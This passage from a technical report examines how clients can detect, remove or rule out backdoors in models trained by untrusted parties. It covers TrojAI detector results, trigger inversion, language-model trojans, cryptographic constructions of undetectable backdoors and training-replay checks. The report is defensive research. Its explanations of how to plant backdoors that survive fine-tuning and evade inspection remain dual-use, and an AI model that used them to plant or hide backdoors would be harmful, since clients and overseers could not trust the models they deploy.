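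Two neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's answers. The fifth neuron in one model therefore needn't correspond to the fifth in another. Reese and colleagues report that sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit-reading networks trained from random weights. For one type of traffic-sign network, however, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Those networks had probably started from the same pretrained model, so their neurons already lined up.

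The town's model would probably be one of these easier cases. If the trainer says which public model it started from, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only what has changed.

In another test, which needs no collection of models, the client adds up the last-layer weights for each class and checks whether one total stands out. If a trigger makes the model assign any input to one class, that class has to cover a much wider range of inputs than the others do, and the connections leading to it tend to have large positive weights. This test would probably miss the blue cross, which affects only potholes, and the town would have only four totals to compare.

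### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers published in 2019, is the classic example of trigger inversion. It assumes a small trigger that makes the network assign any picture to one target class. A small mark is then enough to make a backdoored network classify every road photograph as a lengthwise crack, while a clean network should require a large change.

The client supplies some clean photographs and picks a possible target class t. The program lays a pattern Δ over every photograph x through a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

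x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

It then adjusts m and Δ, much as training adjusts weights, to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ L(F(x′; Θ), t) + λ Σ m

The first sum is small if the network classifies the altered photographs as t, and the second is small if the mask covers little of the picture. The number λ sets the balance between them. The weights Θ stay fixed. The program repeats the search for every class, so the town gets four masks.

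An outlier test then compares the sizes of the masks. If s is the sum of a mask's values, the program finds the median of the four sizes and the median distance from it (MAD), and gives each class an anomaly index:

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The client also gets that class's mask and pattern, which should resemble the trigger.

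The town's four masks are too few for a reliable outlier test. Suppose their sizes are 120, 550, 600 and 640. The median is 575 and the MAD is 45, so the smallest mask has an index of about 6.8, and the model looks backdoored. But sizes of 400, 550, 570 and 600 would give the smallest mask an index of 4.3, which might only mean that one kind of damage is easy to imitate.

The paving company's cross also breaks the assumption that the trigger works on any picture. To find it, the program would have to run a separate search for each ordered pair of classes, such as a search for a mark that makes the model label potholes as lengthwise cracks. That makes 12 searches for the town and 9,900 for a client with 100 classes.

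### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI, a large programme described in a report by Reese and colleagues, tested both approaches. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020, and NIST ran the tests with several other institutes. The testers built 19,264 models for the contests, and about half had backdoors.

In each round, the testers released some labelled models so that teams could build detectors, and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on machines without an internet connection so that nobody could examine the hidden models by hand. In many rounds, NIST held back a further set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the hidden test through repeated submissions.

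Like the town, the teams building the detectors had to judge finished models without having seen them trained. But the teams usually had dozens or hundreds of labelled models of the same kind to learn from. In some later rounds they got only one clean and one backdoored example.

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in eight of the rounds. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

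| Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting traffic signs (2022) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Finding objects in pictures (2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects in pictures (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Answering questions about a text (2023) | 0.97 | – |
| Moving through a simple game world (2023) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
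| Recognising malicious network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models (2024) | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis worked very well on some tasks, but Reese and colleagues found that it worked much less well on large, complex models. One explanation is that a large network doing a simple task has a lot of spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. A road classifier with four classes and 20 million weights may be such a network. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

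The detectors also transferred poorly. One weight-based method had an AUC of 0.96 in the first object-finding round, where the models used two architectures and one dataset. In the second round, with more varied models, none of its versions scored above 0.56. The teams needed a lot of extra work to adapt a detector to a different kind of task, such as from images to text. A client can't download a detector with an AUC of 0.96 and expect it to do as well on a model trained on road photographs.

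Trigger inversion can be slow. In the first object-detection round, detectors had ten minutes per model, but several older methods, including Neural Cleanse, would have needed 50 hours on average. One team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by searching briefly for many possible triggers and then continuing with only the most promising ones.

### Language models

The AUC of 1.00 for large language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those six.

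The testers had also chosen backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked less often, the results varied widely, and in the worst case the AUC fell to roughly the level of guessing. (In an earlier round with smaller language models, weaker backdoors had made little difference.)

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because a program can test small changes to a pixel's colour but can't change one word gradually into another. One solution is to put a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary into the sentence, adjust the weights, and gradually force the mixture towards a single word. This becomes difficult if the trigger is a long phrase.

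One of the teams with a perfect score used BAIT, which looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. It assumes that the attacker trained the model to give one fixed reply. BAIT appends each word in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that word, and checks how much probability the model assigns to the words that follow. If the appended word is the first word of the planted reply, the model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of the reply, even without the trigger. In a larger test with 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. But a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no fixed reply, so BAIT would presumably miss it.

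None of the programme's models had more than 9 billion weights. Reese and colleagues call today's much larger language models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger could be an abstract idea or depend on the course of a conversation.

Newer work has removed some of the practical obstacles. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searches for triggers in language models that classify text, and needs neither the training data nor clean models for comparison. Some ordinary words can look like triggers. In a model that classifies film reviews, for example, "dreadful" may push almost any text into the negative class simply because the model has learned what the word means. The method adds a penalty that steers the search away from such words.

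Weight analysis has also made progress on small language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a rule that uses a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, to rank every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked entry was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test triggers, which makes the result more convincing. Still, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%, and the two models had only around 360 million weights each.

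### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Some models have natural trojans, like the classifier that learned to recognise the road crew's white circles instead of potholes. A detector may flag such a model even though the trainer was honest.

The TrojAI testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. This shows that different detectors often raised false alarms about the same models, though it doesn't prove that all of those models had exploitable weaknesses.

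In a further experiment, the testers searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign networks misread a sign. They found some that worked on clean networks too, though less reliably than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Natural weaknesses can also occur without a visible mark. A network that sorted satellite pictures had a markedly different error rate on military facilities when the picture was taken between eight and nine in the morning.

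If a search finds a small mark that makes the town's model report potholes as lengthwise cracks, the mark may be the paving company's trigger or an accident of training. The difference matters if the town wants to accuse the trainer, but much less for road maintenance, since the paving company could exploit either.

The town can test the mark by pasting it onto a hundred pothole photographs and counting how many the model gets wrong. Weight analysis usually gives a client only a score, which can't be tested this way.

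### What an alarm means

Suppose one returned model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

A client that rejected every flagged model would turn away about 55 clean models for each backdoored one.

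The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. If the client already had good reason to suspect a trainer and put the chance of a backdoor at one in ten, the same alarm would be right two times out of three.

The detector in this example is also better than many of those in TrojAI. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones has an AUC of about 0.98. With an AUC of 0.93, it would catch only about two thirds of backdoored models at the same false alarm rate.

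A second detector can help. If it were equally good and its errors were independent of the first one's, two alarms would raise the chance of a backdoor from 1.8% to about 24%. Combining detectors from different teams did improve results in TrojAI, but the clean models that misled half of the teams at once suggest that the errors are far from independent.

If the detector raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. This holds only if the 90% catch rate applies to that kind of backdoor. A trainer who knows which detector the client will use may be able to lower that rate, and some backdoors are provably undetectable.

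### Removing a backdoor

Since detection is so uncertain, a client could treat every returned model as backdoored and try to remove the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu et al., 2018) describes one way to do this. The client first removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, stopping when accuracy starts to fall. An attacker can get round this by putting the backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task needs, so the client then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data to change those neurons too. The paper tested the method on three backdoored networks, and in some tests the attack success rate fell to 0% while clean accuracy dropped by only 0.4%.

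The TrojAI testers rated removal methods by a measure called fidelity, in which ASR is the attack success rate:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For a clean model, only the second fraction counts. A simple pruning method scored 0.52 on image classifiers and left clean models with an accuracy of just 51%. A client that used it on an honest trainer's model could ruin the model when there was no backdoor to remove.

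The best method for image classifiers, which corrects the signals inside the network while it runs, scored 0.97 in the same comparison. But its developers had trained it on 288 image classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. For large language models, the highest score in the example results that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of NIST's own sample program.

The client can use selective amnesia, another TrojAI method, without knowing the trigger. The client first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the ordinary task with a small number of correctly labelled examples. The town has plenty of labelled photographs for this, but it would need somebody who can run the training.

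A client could also alter the inputs instead of the model. One team blurred pictures before classifying them, because many triggers consist of fine, sharp detail. Blurring might also erase the fine cracks in the town's pictures.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterwards. The testers could measure the attack success rate before and after removal because they knew the triggers, whereas the town doesn't know them and can measure only whether its model still sorts ordinary photographs correctly.

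### What a small client could do

Weight analysis and most forms of trigger inversion need access to the model's weights (white-box access), so a client that can only query the trainer's server cannot use them.

Weight analysis is quick to run but can be expensive to prepare. At the $200 per run assumed earlier, training 100 clean and 100 backdoored road classifiers for comparison would cost the town $40,000 in computing, 20 times the computing cost of developing its own model. Fewer models may be enough in easy cases. In one experiment with small pictures of clothing, a detector trained on only 20 models had an AUC above 0.95.

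Ready-made collections of models are free, but they may not suit the client. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) offers more than 28,000 spare models from the TrojAI rounds, and warns that they "might be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose". The models were trained for tasks such as sorting traffic signs and recognising malware, so they would probably be a poor guide to what a clean road classifier looks like.

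Trigger inversion needs no such collection in its basic form, and the town already has clean photographs. A slow search of 50 hours would cost only $500 at $10 an hour. The greater obstacle is skill, because somebody has to choose the method, adapt it to the model, and decide whether an anomaly index of 4.3 is a reason to worry. The TrojAI teams were specialists, and Reese and colleagues found their detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. An employee who could do this work could probably have trained the road classifier.

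The town could hire an outside specialist instead, but a few weeks of expert work might cost as much as the model did, which is hard to justify for sorting road damage. A bank with an outsourced loan classifier has more reason to pay. It should ask for any suspicious input changes the specialist finds, not just a score, so that its staff can try them on old applications and see whether any the bank refused would now be approved.

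## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can plant certain backdoors that no detector, however well designed, can find in a reasonable time. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that outsources the training of its loan classifier. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank might test the model on held-out data, alter applications slightly to see whether the decision changes, or study the weights. They asked whether any such check could reveal that the trainer can get every application approved.

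### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in this theory consists of two programs, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor does the training. It takes the client's data and produces a classifier h̃, which goes to the client, and a secret key bk, which the trainer keeps. Activate takes an input x and the key, and produces an altered input x′. If the classifier answers +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse", x′ must satisfy

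‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The number γ limits how much Activate may change an input. The paving company's blue cross works only on potholes, but this trainer can reverse the model's answer on any input.

Now let h be a classifier from the honest training program, Train. A detector A receives one classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

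A detector's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so a detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of a signature. "Negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

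A backdoor is black-box undetectable if detectors that can only query the model cannot find it. White-box undetectability is much harder for a trainer to achieve, because the backdoor must also stay hidden from detectors that can read all the weights.

The town's held-out test is a detector in this sense too, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably lower a model's score.

### A signature hidden in the input

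Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any model. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one without the secret key, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

The trainer starts with an honest model h and treats every input as three parts. The first, w, holds nearly all the information. Then come a single bit y and a string σ of n bits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of various numbers. The delivered model computes

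h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, the trainer sets y to 0, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature in place of σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The signature is valid, so the model outputs (−1)⁰ = 1, which means "approve".

Suppose a tester finds an input on which h and h̃ differ. That input must contain a valid signature, since the two models agree on everything else. The tester doesn't have the secret key, so finding the input means forging a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for someone who can read the weights and the public key inside them.

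This argument assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. For a client that can only query the trainer's server, the result is therefore very general and about as well founded as modern cryptography.

The backdoor is also non-replicable. An applicant who buys a signature for one loan can't use it to make a valid signature for the next, whereas anyone who notices the paving company's blue cross can paint another one.

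A client with the weights is better off, because the network contains the code that checks signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. A client who inspects the weights carefully might notice this code and reject the model, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

The input also needs enough room for a signature. One common signature scheme uses 512 bits, while the last two digits of a loan amount hold fewer than seven bits. A short application form may not have enough unimportant digits, but a scanned document would. The paving company couldn't use this method because the signature depends on the rest of the picture, which changes every time the van drives past.

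### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is meant for clients who can read every weight. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by the corresponding number in gᵢ. The honest program draws the numbers in gᵢ from a bell curve and bᵢ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then trains only the weights wᵢ.

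A dishonest trainer runs the same program on the same data, but first picks a secret key bk. It then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. If it is 3.5 for some neuron, adding bk to the input moves the angle inside the cosine by three and a half turns, so a cosine of 0.8 becomes −0.8. The cosine changes sign in every neuron, so the whole sum changes sign and "refuse" becomes "approve".

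Anyone who knew bk could calculate the products and see that they all end in about .5. To everyone else, the gᵢ look like ordinary random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient program that could tell the difference would also solve a hard problem about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in very many dimensions, and the problem is to approximately find or measure the shortest steps between its points. The proof assumes that at least one of two versions of this problem is infeasible for arbitrary lattices, even on a quantum computer.

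"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer that replace negative numbers with zero. Its undetectability relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means detecting that random data vary slightly too much along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. That difficulty relies in turn on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

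Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees both x and x + bk can subtract one from the other to get the key. If a refused applicant came back with a slightly different form and was approved, the bank could apply the same difference to other refused applications and see whether they are approved too. The applicant could prevent this by submitting only the altered form.

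The construction also undermines tests of robustness. A robust training method would guarantee that no small change to an input flips the model's answer. If a trainer can undetectably backdoor such a method, the resulting model looks exactly like a robust one, yet every input has some small change that flips its answer. No efficient test could then certify that a delivered model is robust.

### Deeper networks

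Both of these white-box constructions have only one hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for networks with many layers, and it is undetectable in the statistical sense. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. Their theorem requires three things:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table A of random bell-curve numbers. It produces m results, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes the table.
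- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much (mathematicians call such functions bi-Lipschitz).
- The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, as the brightness values of pixels usually are.

The backdoor is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The trainer picks z first and then draws the rows of A at random, subject to the condition that each row's product with z is almost zero. Everything after that is honest training. For any input x,

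A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The first layer nearly erases the difference between x and x + z. The later layers can't magnify the remainder by much, so the two outputs are almost identical.

This backdoor makes the network treat two inputs as nearly the same even though they are far apart, with every pixel changed, whereas the 2022 constructions make a network give opposite answers to two similar inputs. It would be useless to the paving company, since the altered picture of a pothole would still count as a pothole. It might help somebody get an altered picture past a system that checks whether two pictures match. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use. Only the trainer knows z, so revealing it would prove who trained the model.

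They define the strength of the backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference between two outputs that an outsider can efficiently produce with two different inputs, and the denominator is the difference that the owner of z gets. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models, which caps every detector's advantage, is at most on the order of √(m/n). A larger ratio n/m therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

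A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the first layer reduced them to 1,500, √(m/n) would be about 0.1 and the strength would be roughly 10²⁶ divided by β. If the detection rates for honest and backdoored models can differ by at most that 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of honest models could flag at most 15% of backdoored ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, an alarm would then raise the probability that a model is backdoored from 0.1% to at most about 0.3%.

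By cryptographic standards, though, an advantage of that order isn't negligible. A simple test, adding up the squares of all the numbers in A, comes close to the limit. The total tends to be slightly low in a backdoored network because the rows contain almost nothing in the direction of z. The town has one model and can do little with such a weak signal, but somebody who could examine several hundred models from the same trainer might do better.

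Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers for a simple classifier, which was about 89% accurate, against at most 84% for purely linear models. So a network that meets the three conditions can learn something useful. But n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) was about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) only about 8. At that size, the formulas don't guarantee that the backdoor is well hidden or has any strength.

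In separate tests on a single layer, the researchers planted stronger backdoors than the theorem covers. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, z gave a result of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three search methods was 0.03. Backdoors that strong are not statistically undetectable. The researchers think it plausible that finding them would still take an infeasible amount of computing, but they haven't proved it.

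### How far the theorems reach

The white-box theorems of 2022 and July 2026 don't cover the town's road classifier, because it has many layers and its first layer is trained, not random. It probably also replaces negative numbers with zero, which can make different inputs identical and so breaks the rule about distances. Its last layer reduces 2,048 numbers to four, which also breaks the rule. Bogdanov and colleagues avoided classifiers in their demonstration for this reason. A client that writes its own specification can also decline to use a frozen random layer.

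*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the town's case. It extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy with random noise added, not with an honestly trained model, so it doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise.

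Undetectable backdoors aren't necessarily powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 cosine backdoor has a strength of less than one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find more effective alterations than the key provides. The backdoor is still hidden, but a skilled outsider with a copy of the weights wouldn't need it. It would matter more to a loan applicant who has no copy and wants to buy a working alteration.

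A more general approach hides a signature check with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its text doesn't reveal how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of this approach to a class of neural networks and to language models. They consider it far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor in that work have to contain scrambled circuits, which no client would ordinarily ask for.

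Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This follows from the signature construction for clients that can only query a model, provided the inputs have enough room for a signature. For a client that holds the weights of an ordinary deep network, assuming the risk is a sensible precaution, but it has not yet been proved necessary. The proofs do rule out a detector that works on every kind of model.

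### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of the constructions depend on lattice problems. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by one of its models, on some of these problems. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the well-known problems RingLWE and ModuleLWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

Both involve structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these, unlike generic lattices, have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The new attack exploits this structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory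 behind them.

The backdoor theorems assume that problems are hard for arbitrary lattices, so the attack doesn't touch them:

| Construction | What has to be infeasible | Does the new attack matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (2022) | Reversing a one-way function | Only if the trainer uses a signature scheme based on structured lattices |
| Cosine network (2022) | Finding or measuring short steps in arbitrary lattices | No |
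| Network that replaces negative numbers with zero (2022) | Sparse PCA, planted clique | No, these aren't lattice problems |
| Deep network (2026) | Nothing for hiding the backdoor, arbitrary lattice problems for keeping outsiders from matching it | No |

Even a trainer who used ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme based on structured lattices, would face little risk from the attack at present. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the scheme's smallest version. The trainer could also switch to a scheme that doesn't use lattices.

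The group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case. The refutation has no practical effect on problems of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm still amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

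If somebody found a fast method for arbitrary lattices, the proof that nobody can detect the 2022 cosine backdoor would fail. The 2026 backdoor would stay just as well hidden, because that part of its theorem doesn't depend on any problem being hard. But outsiders might then be able to produce the same effect, an ability otherwise limited to the trainer.

### Why further training may not help

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the road-sign backdoor, but the signature backdoor can survive it. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so the part of the network that checks signatures rejects them all. Small changes to its weights don't alter that, so adjusting them would not reduce the training error.

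Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more extreme result, that a trainer can make a network immune to further training if its neurons output only 0 or 1. The trainer puts three identical copies of the network side by side and adds a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight slightly affects at most one copy, so the other two still form a majority. Training adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing it alone, and since that effect is always zero, the weights never change.

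In practice a client would probably notice this trick, because the network would be about three times as large as it needed to be and fine-tuning would have no effect on its accuracy. The theorem still shows that further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

In 2022, it was an open question whether white-box undetectable backdoors could also survive training. Choudhary and colleagues found in experiments that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in some cases than in others, so they consider fine-tuning unreliable as the only defence.

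### Adding noise to the input

The client can instead leave the model alone and change how it uses it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on many slightly altered copies of each input and averaging the results:

ĥ(x) = average of h̃(x + e) over random noise e

Suppose the bank adds a random amount between −$1,000 and +$1,000 to every loan request before the model sees it. A backdoor changes a request from $20,000 to $20,037. The noisy versions of the first request range from $19,000 to $21,000, and those of the second from $19,037 to $21,037. These ranges overlap by about 98%. Since each answer lies between −1 and +1, the two averages can differ by at most

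2 × 37 / 2,000 = 0.037

This holds whatever the trainer has done to the model. (If the average is very close to zero, even a change of 0.037 could turn a refusal into an approval, so the bank should send such cases to an employee.)

The averaged model is accurate only if the right answer seldom changes within the range of the noise. That is plausible for loans, and the bank can check it by testing the averaged model on its held-out customers. The bank doesn't need access to the weights, and it can estimate the average well with a modest number of queries per application.

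This defence works only if the client knows how large the backdoor's changes could be. A trainer who knows that the bank adds noise of up to $1,000 can build a backdoor that needs a change of $5,000, or one that reacts to the spelling of the address. The trainer can also use an error-correcting code, so that the model still recognises the hidden signal after the noise has damaged part of it. More noise makes the model less accurate, and a trainer might hide a backdoor that the client could block only by adding enough noise to make the model useless. The town would have this problem with the blue cross, which covers so much of the picture that noise strong enough to hide it would also hide the cracks.

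Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A trainer who wants to favour one person can make the model give the wrong answer on every input close to that person's file. All the noisy copies of the file then get the same wrong answer. The affected region is too small to noticeably change the model's overall accuracy.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

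*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* develops a method that avoids the neighbourhood of the suspicious input. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The method has its roots in the 1980s, when computer scientists studied how to get correct answers from faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round to 0 at some large limit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for x + u, then for y − u, and finally for the sum of those two answers. The u cancels out:

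(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

Each request involves random numbers, so P handles all three correctly about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. The user repeats this with fresh values of u and takes the most common answer. It doesn't matter whether somebody has sabotaged P on the pair x and y, because the user almost never asks about that pair.

The same trick can work on a model if the right answers follow a suitable pattern. Suppose a model estimates the yearly cost of maintaining a road from its length and traffic, and the true cost is close to a linear function f, so that f(x + u) = f(x) + f(u). The client can then estimate the cost of road x by querying the model on x + u and u, and subtracting the second answer from the first. In the actual constructions, the client chooses random queries that individually look like ordinary examples, because the model is accurate on most ordinary examples.

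*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that versions of this "local" method work when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. It also gives a "global" method, which produces an entire clean model, for yes-or-no tasks with a certain mathematical structure, such as those where the answer depends on only a few inputs or follows a shallow decision tree. Neither method needs the weights or assumes anything about the model that the client can't check. The assumptions concern the true answers, which the trainer doesn't control.

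The client is guaranteed essentially the same, generally accurate answers whether or not the trainer planted a backdoor. Any individual answer may still be wrong, as with an honestly trained model.

Photographs of roads don't have a suitable pattern, as far as anyone knows. If a picture of a crack is added to a picture of a pothole, the classes of the two pictures don't determine the class of the result. The bank's lending decisions are more likely to have a suitable pattern, since a shallow decision tree might describe them fairly well. But a bank whose decisions are that simple may not need a neural network or an outside trainer.

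## Can the client check the work by having parts of the training run again?

The client can check the training instead of the finished model. If someone repeats the run exactly as specified and gets the same weights, the trainer did the agreed work. Skipped work or a backdoor, even a perfectly hidden one, would make the trainer's weights differ from those of the repeated run.

This requires a complete specification, so a vendor who chose the method would first have to write down every setting.

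### Why a short stretch is easier to repeat

Repeating a whole training run takes as much computing as the original. That would cost the town about $200, but for a large language model the cost can be prohibitive.

The second run will usually end with different weights. A specification can remove most of the causes by fixing the starting weights, the order of the examples and the random numbers, but computers also round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. Graphics processors add very long lists of numbers, and different chips add them in different orders. Each small difference affects the next adjustment of the weights,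 so after thousands of steps the two runs can have very different weights.

Two training runs that start from the same point have little time to drift apart over 50 steps. A verifier can therefore start from a checkpoint that the trainer saved, repeat a short stretch with the same examples, and expect to end very close to the trainer's next checkpoint. Besides the weights, the checkpoint has to contain the position in the data and in the sequence of random numbers, as well as the running averages of recent adjustments that many training programs keep.

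A rerun can match the original training exactly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning of language models. They used settings that make the processor calculate the same way every time and repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched to the last bit. The verifier needed the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. The repeatable settings and the record-keeping made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower.

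### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

With *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) popularised the idea of checking stretches of a training run. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to check the work of computers that share a training job.

The trainer saves the weights W every k steps and records which examples it used in between. The verifier loads the weights from step t, repeats the next k steps, and gets its own version W′ of the later weights. It accepts the stretch if

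distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where the tolerance δ allows for rounding and similar noise. To save computing, the verifier repeats only the few stretches in each pass over the data where the weights changed most. Honest updates tend to be small, so a forger who stitches together unrelated checkpoints should leave a conspicuous jump.

The proof-of-learning researchers argued that someone who had only the final model would need at least as much computing to forge a valid record as to train the model honestly. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced valid records with significantly less computing. They chose the intermediate weights first, then altered training examples until a training step seemed to lead from one checkpoint to the next. A client that supplied the data would probably notice this, because the altered examples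 would no longer match its own copies.

The tolerance is a deeper problem, because a dishonest trainer can stay within δ on every stretch and still move the model a long way over the whole run. It can also tamper during small updates if it knows the verifier checks only large ones. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), all seven original researchers and one new colleague reported that the claim about how much computation forgery takes did not hold, and that a provably robust check would require a better understanding of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey, still listed a forgery-resistant version as future work.

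### Comparing several providers

Jia and Papernot, two of the proof-of-learning researchers, later worked with a new team on a method that needs no records from the trainer. In this 2025 method, called RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect), the client compares the work of several providers.

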